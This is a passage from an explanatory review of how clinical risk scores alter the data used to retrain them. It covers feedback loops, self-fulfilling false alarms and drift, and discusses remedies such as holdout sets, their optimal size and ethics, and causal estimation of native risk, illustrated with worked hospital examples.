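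The kidney model simulation depends much less on neglect. At the 5% rate, the researchers changed 18 deaths into survivals, under 2% of the total, and specificity still fell by five points. A few difficult cases seem to have a large effect on specificity when sensitivity is fixed at 90%. The new model's AUC was steadier, falling from 0.86 to 0.83 even at the 50% rate.

This second result matters to hospitals that never refit a score. A model for sepsis or kidney injury can alter the records used to build every later model of death, and the analysts who build the later model may not know about the earlier one. The simulations also distorted calibration. Retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as one would expect when doctors prevent predicted deaths, while the models built after the kidney model tended to overestimate it.

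Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies. One added a covariate marking patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, and the other removed those patients from the training data. For the retrained model, the remedies restored most of the lost precision but not the lost specificity. For the model built after the kidney model, they helped at low intervention rates but made no noticeable difference at high ones.

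In a third simulation, the kidney and mortality models ran side by side. When doctors acted on one model's prediction, the researchers counted the other model's earlier prediction as invalid because the patient's condition had changed. When doctors acted on 75% of correct predictions, the proportion of predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 45% to 33% for kidney injury and from 49% to 35% for death. These falls result almost entirely from the counting rule. About 25% of the kidney predictions and 30% of the mortality predictions had become invalid, and reducing the original accuracy by those proportions gives nearly the same figures. In a real hospital, many actions would leave the other prediction roughly right.

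### Errors that make themselves true

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a self-fulfilling loop using data from 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, in which about 10% of patients died. In the simulation, a model sometimes predicts death for a patient who would have survived. Doctors who trust the prediction switch the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and that death enters the next model's training data. Correct predictions don't change outcomes.

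The model started with a false positive rate of 20%, so it gave alerts for a fifth of the patients who would have survived. When doctors followed every prediction, the rate kept rising as Adam and colleagues updated the model. Anyone monitoring only the AUC would have missed this increase. The AUC of a logistic regression stayed roughly the same throughout, because the updates raised patients' risk estimates without changing their ranking much.

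Full compliance makes this an extreme scenario. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 would die without the model. With a false positive rate of 20%, another 180 die of the 900 who would have survived, so mortality rises from 10% to 28% in the first batch of patients. A hospital would surely notice before it first refitted the model. Adam and colleagues call their work a worst-case analysis, and they found that the false positive rate rose more slowly when clinicians sometimes relied on their own judgement.

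They also simulated clinicians who trust the model less as its false positive rate rises. This slowed the loop for gradient-boosted trees but not for random forests. The random forest's alert threshold rose quickly as the data changed, which lowered its false positive rate on the original, uncorrupted records. The simulated clinicians judged the model by those records, so they went on trusting it.

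Adam and colleagues returned to the problem in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022). They used about 31,000 stays from the same hospital and data sets on income and credit risk. Again, every false alarm came true. They left out predictions that prevent the event, which they regard as a different phenomenon, so their results don't cover a score like the one in the drug example.

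False alarms can only add positive outcomes to the data, so the direction of the damage follows from the assumptions. The comparisons between methods are more informative. When the initial false positive rate was 20%, neural networks with several layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, because a flexible model can learn the false outcomes in more detail. At 10%, the difference was not clear. Standard techniques that keep a network from fitting noise, such as randomly switching off some of its units during training, slowed the damage substantially.

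The alert threshold also affected how well the models performed in later years. A common method is to choose the threshold that maximises the F1 score, which balances the proportion of alerts that are correct against the proportion of events that the model catches. For the hospital data, this gave a false positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a rate of 9% slightly lowered the initial F1 score, but models using it had a better AUC on average in later years.

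Partial compliance did less harm than expected from the number of false alarms alone. A model with a 20% false positive rate deteriorated less when half of its false alarms came true than a model with a 10% rate did when all of them came true. Both models added about the same number of deaths caused by false alarms to the data for the first update. But with half compliance, the false alarms that came true were a random selection, so the data also included similar patients who had survived.

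Keeping old records offered some protection. Suppose analysts have 1,000 clean records and add 2,000 new ones, 90% of them from patients who would have survived. With a constant false positive rate of 20%, 360 of the new records have false outcomes. These make up 12% of the data if the analysts keep the old records, or 18% if they discard them. In simulations on the income data, more frequent updates made no significant difference when analysts kept all the records, but did considerable damage when they used only recent ones.

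Adam and colleagues (2020) found that refitting on the past year alone was among the worst practices they tested when the feedback loop was present. This conflicts with the usual advice for drift, which is to favour recent data. They cite earlier work in which the same practice gave the best results after the Boston hospital changed its record system.

### Retraining when nobody acts on the predictions

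In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied how much retraining helps when there is drift but no feedback. They used all 589,310 visits to the emergency department of a hospital in Perth, Australia, between 2016 and 2023. Their model predicted at triage, when a nurse first assesses a patient, whether the hospital would admit them. They fitted it to the first two years of data and tested it on the other six, with and without retraining.

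| Measure, average for 2018–2023 | Never retrained | Retrained every six months | Retrained every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Specificity | 90.8% | 95.4% | 95.1% |
| Sensitivity | 65.6% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| Error in the number of beds needed per day | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Retraining every six months cut the bed error by almost half, although the AUC rose by less than 0.02. Retraining twice as often brought no further benefit. Even with retraining, the bed error grew over the years. Each new model used all the previous data, so recent changes had limited weight. Performance was worst in early 2022, when Western Australia had its first major wave of COVID-19.

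The model ran only on past records, so its predictions could not change who was admitted, but in live use they might. A manager who expects 40 admissions may free 40 beds, and doctors may admit borderline patients more readily when beds are available. The forecast would then owe some of its apparent accuracy to its own influence on admissions.

Vaid and colleagues compared retrained models with and without interventions, so the performance losses they found reflect feedback but not the benefit of keeping up with drift. Williams and colleagues measured that benefit in a setting without feedback. Neither study weighs the two effects against each other, which a hospital needs to do in its own data when deciding whether to retrain.

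Adam and colleagues (2020) compared three random forests on the same hospital records over two decades. Without feedback, a model updated every year did much better than one fitted to the earliest records and never updated. With feedback and full compliance, the model that was never updated did better. The ranking must therefore switch at some intermediate strength of feedback, which probably differs between hospitals. The comparison is only a rough guide to drift, because the database alters the dates of patients' visits to protect their privacy.

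### What live predictions have changed

Some of the clearest evidence that an algorithm's output changes behaviour comes from online search. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2024 experiment by Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, who used a browser extension to vary the position of search results at random. Search engines order results by estimated relevance, so people may click on the top ones because they are relevant or simply because they are at the top. Randomising the positions separates the two effects.

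The experiment estimates the search engine's performative power, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's term for how much a platform can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. The search engine could do to everyone what the extension did to a few volunteers, so its power is at least as great as the effect of position, provided that one person's results do not influence another person's clicks. If moving a page down one place cut its share of clicks from 30% to 20%, for instance, the search engine could take away a third of the page's clicks with that one small change. But the effect of position depends on the site, and in the data from the fashion shop ZOZOTOWN it was almost too small to detect.

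Medicine offers direct evidence of a jump at a treatment threshold. Doctors classify newborns under 1,500 grams as having very low birth weight. Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* cites a 2021 study by Chyn, Gold and Hastings of how care changes at a birth-weight threshold. Babies a few grams either side of the threshold are otherwise nearly identical, so a sudden difference in their care or later outcomes must be due to the classification. This method, called regression discontinuity, works wherever people act on a cut-off.

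The birth-weight evidence is relevant to how people respond to scores, but it involves no feedback loop, because birth weight is a measurement and treating one baby does not change the measured weight of the next.

A retrospective analysis of house prices comes closer to showing a full feedback loop. The property website Zillow publishes an estimated value for each home, the Zestimate, which buyers and sellers can see before they agree on a price. According to Adam and colleagues (2022), an analysis by Malik (2020) found that the estimates amplified errors in prices, and in particular that overestimates pushed prices up. Those prices can then enter the data behind later estimates. The estimates were not randomly assigned, so the analysis has to separate their effect from other influences on prices.

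Large changes after deployment sometimes have causes other than the predictions. Liu and colleagues report that the number of people held in jail before trial in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced an algorithmic risk assessment in 2017. But they warn that such tools often come with wider reforms of prosecution and bail, so it is hard to tell how much the tool contributed. An analyst who refitted the score on the later data would face the same difficulty.

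Trials avoid this problem. In a six-year randomised trial described by Liu and colleagues, a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. Suppose a group of students has a 50% risk of not graduating, and advising lowers that risk to 43%. If the amount of advice rose in proportion to the score, the slope of the update map would be only about −0.14, and naive refitting would quickly settle at a score of about 44%.

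If the university instead advised everyone above a strict cut-off, the scores could still alternate, but only for students whose risk without advice was less than seven points above the cut-off. An effect of this size would leave most students' priority unchanged. But seven points is the average effect, and some students may respond much more strongly. It is also the effect of the whole programme, including the advisers' work, so the predictions alone may have contributed little.

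### A warning system with little effect

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, one of the most closely studied prediction systems in American schools, estimates how likely each middle-school student is to graduate on time. According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), schools receive a list of their students twice a year, labeled green for low risk, yellow for moderate and red for high.

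*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using nearly a decade of its data and models. Liu and colleagues summarise the result as weak or null effects on students' success. The study was observational, so it cannot rule out a small benefit as firmly as a large trial could.

The researchers attribute this mainly to how risk is distributed across schools, not to bad predictions. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that in Wisconsin, where schools are highly segregated, data on whole schools or districts predict dropout as reliably as data on individual students. If most of the risk comes from the school, teachers can learn little from a red label next to one name about which student to help. In the 2025 version of the study, Perdomo and colleagues argue that individual predictions are of doubtful value in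 such a setting, even if they are highly accurate and effective help exists. Perdomo suggests that directing support to entire schools would be a more practical way to raise graduation rates.

Many schools may also have done nothing with the labels, much as caseworkers largely ignored the tool that recommended employment programmes. A null effect on graduation could mean either that teachers ignored the labels or that the help didn't work. A hospital model can also have little effect because it misses most of the patients it is meant to find, so its alerts can't prompt earlier treatment for them. Liu and colleagues cite an external evaluation in which the Epic Sepsis Model, widely used in US hospitals, failed to identify 67% of patients with sepsis while giving alerts for 18% of all patients.

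Farina and Perdomo cite the Wisconsin, search and birth-weight studies as evidence that predictions in practice do not have the weak, gradual influence that the convergence theorems require. The Wisconsin labels change abruptly at a cut-off. But if the labels hardly affect students' outcomes, they also hardly affect the data used to train the next model. In that case, retraining is safe from feedback only because the predictions are ineffective.

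### The missing evidence on repeated updates

None of these studies of live systems measures how a score changes over several rounds of refitting on data from its own use. The Wisconsin study covers many years of models, but it examines whether the system helped students graduate. On this evidence, the alternation that Liley and colleagues describe remains a mathematical prediction, and the steep losses that Vaid and colleagues report come only from altering old records. In 2025, Balcarcel and colleagues still described evidence and guidance on updating clinical models as scarce.

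One reason may be that hospitals often don't record what doctors do with a prediction. Vaid and colleagues criticise installing models in electronic record systems, often through the software's vendor, without tracking their use. Outcomes changed by a prediction then stay in the records unmarked, where any later model can learn from them. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking which patients' care a model has influenced. Such a record would show which outcomes a prediction may have changed, but not what would have happened without the prediction.

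## Keeping a group without scores

A hospital can learn what happens to patients without predictions by leaving some patients without a score. Liley and colleagues suggested this in 2021 as one of three remedies for naive updating. *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a full method, works out how many people to leave without a score, and argues that the alternatives usually do more harm.

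### How the method works

Shortly before a hospital replaces its score, it randomly chooses some patients, called the holdout set, and computes no score for them. Holdout patients can still receive any treatment, and their doctors decide on care as they would if the score did not exist. All other patients receive scores. Analysts then fit the new score to the holdout set alone. The hospital uses the new score until the next update, when it draws a new holdout set.

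In the drug example, held-out patients stay on the drug and 30% of them are admitted, compared with 20% of scored patients. The new score for patients on the drug is therefore 30% again, so doctors keep stopping the drug and the scores never alternate. If native risk has drifted to 35%, the holdout set shows that too.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend choosing the holdout set as late as possible, because any drift after that point makes the new score out of date. Slow outcomes limit how late this can be. In the yearly admission example, analysts don't know who was admitted until November, so they must hold patients out in January, and the new score is almost a year old when doctors first see it.

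### Why untreated patients are not a substitute

Fitting a new score to patients who were scored but not treated does not reliably replace withholding scores from a group, because doctors do not choose the untreated patients at random. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but half of them have a warning sign that doctors can see and the score does not use. The risk is 60% with the sign and 20% without it. Before the hospital had a score, doctors overlooked the sign and treated nobody, so native risk was 40%. Doctors who see a score of 40% now examine these patients closely and treat everyone with the sign. The untreated patients have a 20% risk, so a score fitted to them would be half the native risk. If doctors treated all 100, the hospital would have no untreated patients to fit the new score to.

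Usual care also includes some treatment. Some pregnant women take aspirin to prevent complications even if nobody has calculated their risk, so researchers could not measure native risk by leaving every treated woman out of the data.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem for lenders, who see repayment only from applicants they accept. In its example, the deployed model accepts only one kind of person, so the data contain no outcomes for anyone else. Retraining can then end arbitrarily far from the true stable model.

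If some doctors choose not to use the score, their patients may already form a holdout set. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept such a group if its patients are typical of the population and its doctors behave as others would without a score. Doctors who ignore a score may well differ from their colleagues, so a hospital would need to check whether they do.

### How many people to hold out

A small holdout set leads to an inaccurate score for everyone who receives one in the next epoch. A large one leaves many people without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues combine the two effects in a total cost:

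l(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

N is the number of people in one epoch who could receive a score, and n is the number held out. k₁ is the expected cost per person without a score, and k₂(n) is the expected cost per person in the next epoch who receives a score from a model fitted to n held-out people. The cost can be the number of events, or it can include the expense of treatment. The second term has N − n people instead of N because the formula assumes the hospital will hold out a similar number in the next epoch.

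A single best size exists if k₁ does not depend on n, each additional person's data improve the score but by less than the last person's, and a score fitted to very few people is worse than no score while one fitted to enough people is better. Holding out one more person then lowers the total cost at first, because the next score improves a lot. Each further person improves it less, until the improvement no longer makes up for that person's own loss. If a score based on no data is already at least as good as usual care, holding people out is worthwhile only when their data improve the score enough to outweigh the loss to the people held out.

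Suppose that N = 10,000, k₁ = 0.10 and k₂(n) = 0.06 + 4/n, with cost measured in events. Multiplying out gives

l(n) = 596 + 0.04n + 40,000/n

The sum of the last two terms is smallest where they are equal, at n = 1,000.

| People held out | Events among them | Event rate with the new score | Events among people with a score | Total events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 990 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 50 | 6.8% | 646 | 696 |
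| 1,000 | 100 | 6.4% | 576 | 676 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 6.2% | 496 | 696 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 6.08% | 304 | 804 |

Without any score there would be 1,000 events, and a holdout set of 100 people would not reduce that number. The total changes little near the best size, but it rises faster when the holdout set is too small than when it is too large. Holding out 900 people too few adds 324 events, compared with 17 for holding out 900 too many. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore advise choosing a size that is slightly too large if in doubt.

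For a population of size N, the best holdout size in this example is √(4N/0.04), or 10√N. Increasing the population from 10,000 to a million raises the best holdout size from 1,000 to 10,000, so the share held out falls from 10% to 1%. Small hospitals do much worse. One with 400 patients would hold out 200 of them and have 36 events, compared with 40 without a score.

The formula leaves out the option of keeping the old score, which requires no holdout set. In the example, 676 of 10,000 people have the event with the update, so over a single epoch the update is worthwhile only if drift has raised the event rate under the old score above 6.76%.

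### Costs over many updates

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compare strategies over a long period in which native risk drifts. Let f(x) be the native risk of a person with covariates x at a given time, and r(x; ρ) the same person's risk while a score ρ is in use. (They write g for r, but g already stands for the intervention function.) They measure each strategy by its excess events, the number beyond those that would occur if doctors always knew the exact native risk.

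Their theorems assume that native risk and the mix of people change gradually, and that about N people arrive in each unit of time. They also assume that a fitted score's average squared error is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training records. Finally, they assume that an exact native-risk score lowers the event rate, and that the excess events under any other score are proportional to its average squared error as an estimate of native risk.

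Under these assumptions, a hospital that uses holdout sets can keep its total cost over a fixed period from growing faster than N to the power 2/3. If δ is the time between refits, the cost has three parts which, leaving out constants, add up to

n/δ + N/n + δN

These come from the people held out at each refit, the sampling error in the scores, and the drift between refits. Setting n = N^(1/3) and δ = N^(−1/3) makes each part equal to N^(2/3). If the population grows 1,000-fold, the cost grows at most about 100-fold, but the hospital must refit ten times as often, with a holdout set ten times as large each time.

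A hospital can't keep shortening the interval between refits if outcomes take months to appear. With a fixed interval, the cost is proportional to N even with a holdout set, because everyone's score goes out of date between refits. The best holdout size then grows with √N, as in the worked example. An "oracle", a hypothetical analyst who sees outcomes under usual care without withholding any scores, would incur the same cost from drift. As N grows, the ratio of the holdout strategy's cost to the oracle's approaches 1.

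Without a holdout set, total harm grows at least in proportion to N, even with frequent refits. A score that is never updated becomes less accurate as native risk drifts, however many people it serves. For naive updating, the proof covers two consecutive epochs. If the first score is inaccurate, it does harm in the first epoch. If it is accurate, doctors use it to prevent events, so the records no longer show native risk and the next score is inaccurate. The harm per person over the two epochs therefore cannot fall below a fixed minimum.

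The same lower bound applies to any method whose error does not vanish as data accumulate, which follows almost directly from the assumption that harm is proportional to error. The claim that holdout sets have no serious alternative therefore depends on whether another method can recover native risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that the records of scored patients do not determine native risk, and argue that unpredictable drift makes older records unreliable. They leave open whether extra information, such as detailed treatment records, could be enough to recover it. If nothing drifts, the best strategy is to keep the first score.

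A simulation illustrates the theory with 200,000 people at each of 50 time points and a refit every ten. Doctors intervene on the 10% of people with the highest scores, and the holdout set is either half or all of the people at the last time point before a refit. Excess events jump briefly whenever people are held out, but otherwise stay low. They grow with drift if the hospital never updates the score, and rise sharply under naive updating.

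### The pre-eclampsia score

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the method to ASPRE, a score for pre-eclampsia that draws on ultrasound scans in early pregnancy. Pre-eclampsia is a pregnancy complication that involves high blood pressure and can endanger mother and baby. Doctors can use the score to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but carries a slight risk of its own, so they do not give it to everyone.

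The plan is for a population of 5 million people, with the score refitted every five years. Most of the inputs come from published studies.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Pregnancies in five years (N) | 400,000 |
| Share of women who receive aspirin | 10% |
| Untreated risk in the 10% whom existing guidelines would select | 5.4% |
| Untreated risk in the other 90% | 2.4% |
| Risk that remains after aspirin | 63% of the untreated risk |
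| Average risk without a score (k₁) | 2.35% |

To estimate k₂(n), they needed to know how the score improves with more data. They did not have the original patient records, so they simulated similar ones, fitted logistic regressions to samples of different sizes, and calculated how many cases would occur if the 10% of women with the highest scores took aspirin. They then found the best size with two algorithms, each using estimates of k₂ at 120 sample sizes.

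The parametric algorithm assumes that k₂(n) has the form an^(−b) + c and estimates a, b and c. It chooses each new sample size to narrow the confidence interval for the best holdout size as much as possible. The other algorithm, called emulation, fits a flexible curve to the total cost and tracks how uncertain the curve is at each point. It tries the sizes most likely to improve on the lowest cost found so far. In separate tests, the parametric algorithm was more precise when its formula was right. When the cost curve had two low points, the parametric algorithm chose a size between them that was far from optimal, while emulation found both. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest using emulation if the two algorithms disagree.

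For ASPRE, the parametric and emulation algorithms roughly agreed. The parametric algorithm gave a best holdout size of 12,684 (90% confidence interval 10,811 to 14,556), with 8,177 expected cases over five years. Emulation gave a best size of 13,313, with 8,164 expected cases. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend holding out around 12,000 pregnancies, about 3% of the total, late in the five-year period (the figure in their abstract is around 10,000). The estimated risk is 2.35% for women in the holdout set and 2.03% for women with the new score, a difference of about 40 cases among 12,684 women.

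The confidence interval does not account for some problems with the inputs. The risk without a score comes from a study in which 2.7% of women developed pre-eclampsia, while the risk with a score comes from data in which 2.5% did. This mismatch accounts for about 0.23 of the 0.32 percentage point difference in risk between the two groups. If both figures used the same prevalence, going without a score would look less harmful and the best holdout set would be larger. The calculation also overstates how many cases aspirin prevents, because it multiplies treated women's risk by 0.37 although aspirin leaves 63% of the risk. A health service adopting the plan would need to redo the calculation with its own data.

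### Does harm grow with squared error?

The long-run theorems rely on the assumption that harm is proportional to the squared error in native risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend it by supposing that doctors do best with a score that is exactly right. If harm also changes smoothly with the score, it grows roughly with the square of the error when the error is small. They show that the main results still hold in a modified form if the harm only lies between two powers of the squared error.

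An exaggerated score can sometimes be better than the exact native risk. In the linear example with b = 0.5, an accurate score of 60% leads to an event rate of 30%, while an exaggerated score of 80% leads to 20%. If harm is measured by the number of events, as in the theorems, the exaggerated score does less harm. The assumption that the exact native risk is the best score is more plausible if treatment also counts as a harm, or if treating one person too intensively leaves less for others.

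When the number of treatments is fixed, only the ranking of patients matters, so halving every score creates a large error but does no harm, because the same patients are treated. When treatment depends on a threshold, an error matters only if it puts a score on the wrong side of that threshold. Even an exact native-risk score may direct treatment to people who benefit little from it.

These objections don't apply to the formula l(n), because a hospital can estimate k₂(n) without squared error, as the pre-eclampsia calculation did by counting cases. But the general proof that holdout sets beat naive updating does depend on the squared-error assumption. A hospital with a fixed number of treatments may gain little from a holdout set if naive updating would leave its patients in the same order.

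### What doctors learn from scores

The method also assumes that doctors treat held-out patients as if the score had never existed. Doctors who have seen high scores for patients on a certain drug may begin taking patients off it without being prompted. Suppose they do so for four fifths of the held-out patients who take it. The admission rate among those patients is then 22% instead of 30%. This is below the 25% threshold, so the new score no longer prompts doctors to stop the drug.

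Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that a lasting change in doctors' habits is a form of drift. If doctors will keep stopping the drug in four fifths of cases whatever the score, usual care has improved and 22% is the correct native risk. The danger is that a habit lasts long enough to affect the holdout set and then fades once the scores are low. In the example, the admission rate would return to 30%, and the hospital would not find out until the next update.

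They suggest assigning some doctors only held-out patients and others only scored ones. This stops doctors from applying what they learn from one patient's score to another patient in the same epoch. Doctors can still apply what they learned from scores in earlier epochs, so the method works only if that learning fades before the next epoch. Where a score based on no data is about as good as usual care, they also suggest giving held-out patients a score based purely on expert opinion, without telling doctors which patients have one.

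A similar problem can arise when both groups share a limited number of appointments. If patients with high scores fill them, held-out patients may receive less care than they would have before the score existed. Their outcomes would then overstate native risk.

### The ethical objection

In the worked example, 100 of the 1,000 held-out people have the event. If the group had received scores as good as the next model's, 64 would have had it, which is 36 fewer. The hospital chose these people at random and may not have asked them, and most of the benefit of holding them out goes to other people in the next epoch.

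Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that leaving some people without scores looks ethically doubtful, but argue that having no holdout set is often worse, because an inaccurate score harms people throughout the population, while a holdout set confines most of the harm to a small group. They make an exception where leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable, which they describe as an infinite k₁. A hospital in that position has to accept a less accurate score.

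Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, are more cautious, although two of them also worked on the method. They accept that a better total outcome may not justify withholding scores, especially without consent. A doctor has a duty to use information that could help their patient. Patients who do not know they are in the holdout set may reasonably expect a score, and secrecy could damage trust in the health system. But never updating a score, or updating it naively, also harms patients, so Chislett and colleagues conclude that every option violates some ethical principle and that hospitals must weigh the risks.

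The usual justification for randomised trials does not apply to keeping a group without scores. Researchers may assign treatments at random when the medical community is uncertain which is better. By the time a hospital updates a score, it should already have evidence that the score helps, because otherwise it would have no reason to keep it.

Chislett and colleagues compare two real models. SPARRA estimates the one-year risk of emergency admission for patients in Scotland, and family doctors receive the scores every month. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout set defensible here because the danger is seldom immediate and the score is only a small part of a doctor's decision. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its estimates every 15 minutes for patients already in hospital, where a missed alert could be fatal. Chislett and colleagues call withholding its scores a gross violation of research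 ethics, even if patients agree to it, because they are too vulnerable to consent freely.

The sepsis argument assumes that the alerts help, but the Epic model missed most cases in the external evaluation described earlier. If its alerts add little to what doctors already notice, withholding them does little harm, but the hospital should also reconsider using the model. The more a score helps patients, the more harm a hospital does both by withholding it and by letting it become inaccurate.

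### Individuals, clinics or volunteers

Choosing individuals at random gives the most representative holdout set and spreads the burden evenly between social groups. But seeking consent is then difficult, because the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. In the UK, analysts do not necessarily need consent to fit a model to health records, but Chislett and colleagues argue that withholding a score is a further step that may require it.

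Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices but can make the new score less accurate. If volunteers are healthier than other people in ways that the records do not show, the new score will underestimate everyone else's risk. Balancing the volunteers by age, sex or ethnicity cannot correct for unrecorded differences. Chislett and colleagues add that consent would not excuse exposing volunteers to serious harm.

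A hospital system can instead choose whole clinics at random to go without scores. Every patient in a clinic then receives the same standard of care, and doctors do not have to switch between patients with and without scores. But care then depends on where people live, and a few clinics may not represent the whole population.

Patients from the same clinic also provide less information than the same number chosen individually, as in a trial that randomises wards. With the figures from the earlier ward example, clustering roughly triples the sampling variance of an average. If it has the same effect on the score in the worked example, the best holdout size rises from 1,000 to about 1,730, and the expected number of events from 676 to 726. Chislett and colleagues leave the exact comparison of sample sizes open.

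Nobody had planned a holdout set for the fourth version of SPARRA. According to Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, three of whom worked on that update, the analysts refitted the model naively and then gave each patient the higher of the old and refitted scores. In the drug example, this rule would keep the score at 30% instead of letting it fall to 20%, but it would also keep it at 30% if native risk had really dropped to 22%. Repeating the rule at every update would make the overestimates worse, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider it acceptable for a single update but not in the long term.

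## Modelling, fixing or stacking the interventions

A hospital can give every patient a score, with no holdout set, in three ways. It can estimate native risk from detailed treatment records, but only if they cover everything that matters and doctors have treated some similar patients differently. It can also avoid having to estimate native risk, either by prescribing how doctors respond to a score or by keeping every old score in use alongside the new one.

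### Recording patients again after treatment

Liley and colleagues suggest recording patients' covariates a second time. In the hospital example, analysts would record medication in January, when they compute the scores, and again in February, after doctors have responded. In December they would fit the new score to the February records.

Suppose doctors stop the drug for four in five of the patients with a 30% score, and their choice has nothing to do with blood pressure. The admission rate in this group is then 22%, and naive updating would make that the new score. But the February records distinguish the patients who are off the drug, whose rate is 20%, from those still on it, whose rate is 30%. A patient who arrives on the drug therefore correctly gets a new score of 30%.

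Comparing the two sets of records also shows how doctors changed prescriptions at each score, so analysts learn part of g as well as f. In the model, the response depends only on the score and the medication. Patients of different ages on the same drug have different scores, so a single year can show the response at many scores. The hospital could then calculate which score would prevent the most admissions. Kehrenberg and colleagues similarly point out that anyone who knows the distribution map well enough to simulate it can retrain a model as often as they like without deploying it.

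The method fails if every doctor follows the 25% threshold, because then nobody in this age group is still on the drug in February and analysts can't estimate its effect on them directly from the records. They could estimate it from younger patients, who stayed on the drug because their scores were lower, but only by assuming that it is equally harmful at both ages.

It also fails if doctors change something the analysts don't record. If they treat these patients' high blood pressure instead of stopping the drug, the February records show the same admission rate with the drug as without it, so the drug looks harmless. Analysts therefore need a second measurement of everything doctors might have changed. They can easily look up prescriptions, but a blood pressure reading takes an appointment, and the patients who come back for one may not be typical.

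### Risk under a stated treatment

If analysts know which treatment each patient received, they can estimate

E[Y | X, do(T = t)]

which is the risk that people with covariates X would have if they all received treatment t. Statisticians call this prediction under interventions. If t is "no treatment", the result is the treatment-naïve risk that Sperrin and colleagues want alerts to show.

Suppose now that doctors take blood pressure into account. Of 1,000 patients who are on the drug and have a score of 30%, half have high blood pressure. Doctors stop the drug for 80% of the patients with high blood pressure and 20% of the others.

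| Blood pressure | Drug | Patients | Admissions | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Stopped | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| High | Continued | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Normal | Stopped | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Normal | Continued | 400 | 80 | 20% |

There are 250 admissions, so a naive refit gives a score of 25%. Fitting the score only to patients who continued the drug gives 24%, while the rate among patients who stopped is 26%. Stopping the drug lowers the risk by 10 points at either blood pressure level, but it appears slightly harmful because most of the patients who stopped had high blood pressure.

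To correct for this, analysts estimate the risk separately at each blood pressure and then average over all 1,000 patients. If everyone had continued the drug, 200 of the 500 patients with high blood pressure and 100 of the others would have been admitted, a rate of 30%. If everyone had stopped, the rate would have been 20%. Inverse weighting, which Feng and colleagues use for monitoring, gives the same answer. A patient with high blood pressure had a 20% chance of continuing, so each one who did counts as five, while each patient with normal blood pressure who continued counts as 1.25. The 40 admissions among those with high blood pressure who continued and the 80 among those with normal blood pressure who continued become 40 × 5 + 80 × 1.25 = 300, or 30% of all patients.

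The calculation becomes harder when doctors reconsider treatment during the year. A blood pressure reading in June influences the next prescription, but it also reflects February's treatment. Comparing only patients with the same June reading therefore hides part of the effect of February's treatment, while ignoring the reading leaves out a reason for June's treatment. Marginal structural models solve this problem by weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of their whole treatment history. A patient who had a 50% chance of their February treatment and then a 20% chance of their June treatment counts as ten patients. Liley and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Sperrin and colleagues that uses these models to adjust for treatments patients start after the prediction.

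All of these calculations assume no unmeasured confounding, meaning that the records include everything that influences both treatment and outcome. Without blood pressure readings, the analysts would know only that the rate was 26% among patients who stopped the drug and 24% among those who continued. They could not recover the correct figures of 20% and 30% from these, however many patients they had.

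The calculations also require overlap, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. If doctors had stopped the drug for all 500 patients with high blood pressure, the second row of the table would be empty. If they had stopped it for 98%, ten patients would remain in that row, each counting as 50, and the estimated average risk would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. These methods therefore become less informative as doctors act on a score more consistently.

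### Asking doctors what they would have done

To estimate native risk, analysts need to know which treatment patients would receive without a score. Boeken and colleagues propose a way to find this out while the score is in use. The doctor records the treatment they intend to give, then sees the score and can change their mind.

Let Z stand for the treatment and the blood pressure. Native risk is then

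E[Y | X, do(no score)] = E[ E[Y | X, Z, do(score)] | X, do(no score) ]

The inner expectation is the risk for each combination of treatment and blood pressure, given in the last column of the example's table. The outer expectation averages these risks over the treatments that doctors intended. Suppose doctors would have stopped the drug for 100 of the 500 patients with high blood pressure and for nobody else. The expected number of admissions is 100 × 0.3 + 400 × 0.4 + 500 × 0.2 = 290, so native risk is 29%, slightly lower than the treatment-naïve risk of 30%.

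Boeken and colleagues call the procedure repeated regression. Analysts fit one model to the actual treatments and outcomes, use it to calculate each patient's expected outcome under the intended treatment, and fit the new score to those expected outcomes. They need Z only for fitting, so the finished score can run on just the January covariates.

A hospital can also use this approach to test a new score before releasing it. Some doctors see the new score and record what they would do, while colleagues who haven't seen it decide on the actual treatment. In the original drug example, doctors who saw the naively refitted score of 20% would record that they'd leave patients on the drug. The hospital could then predict a rise in admissions and reject the update before it harmed anyone.

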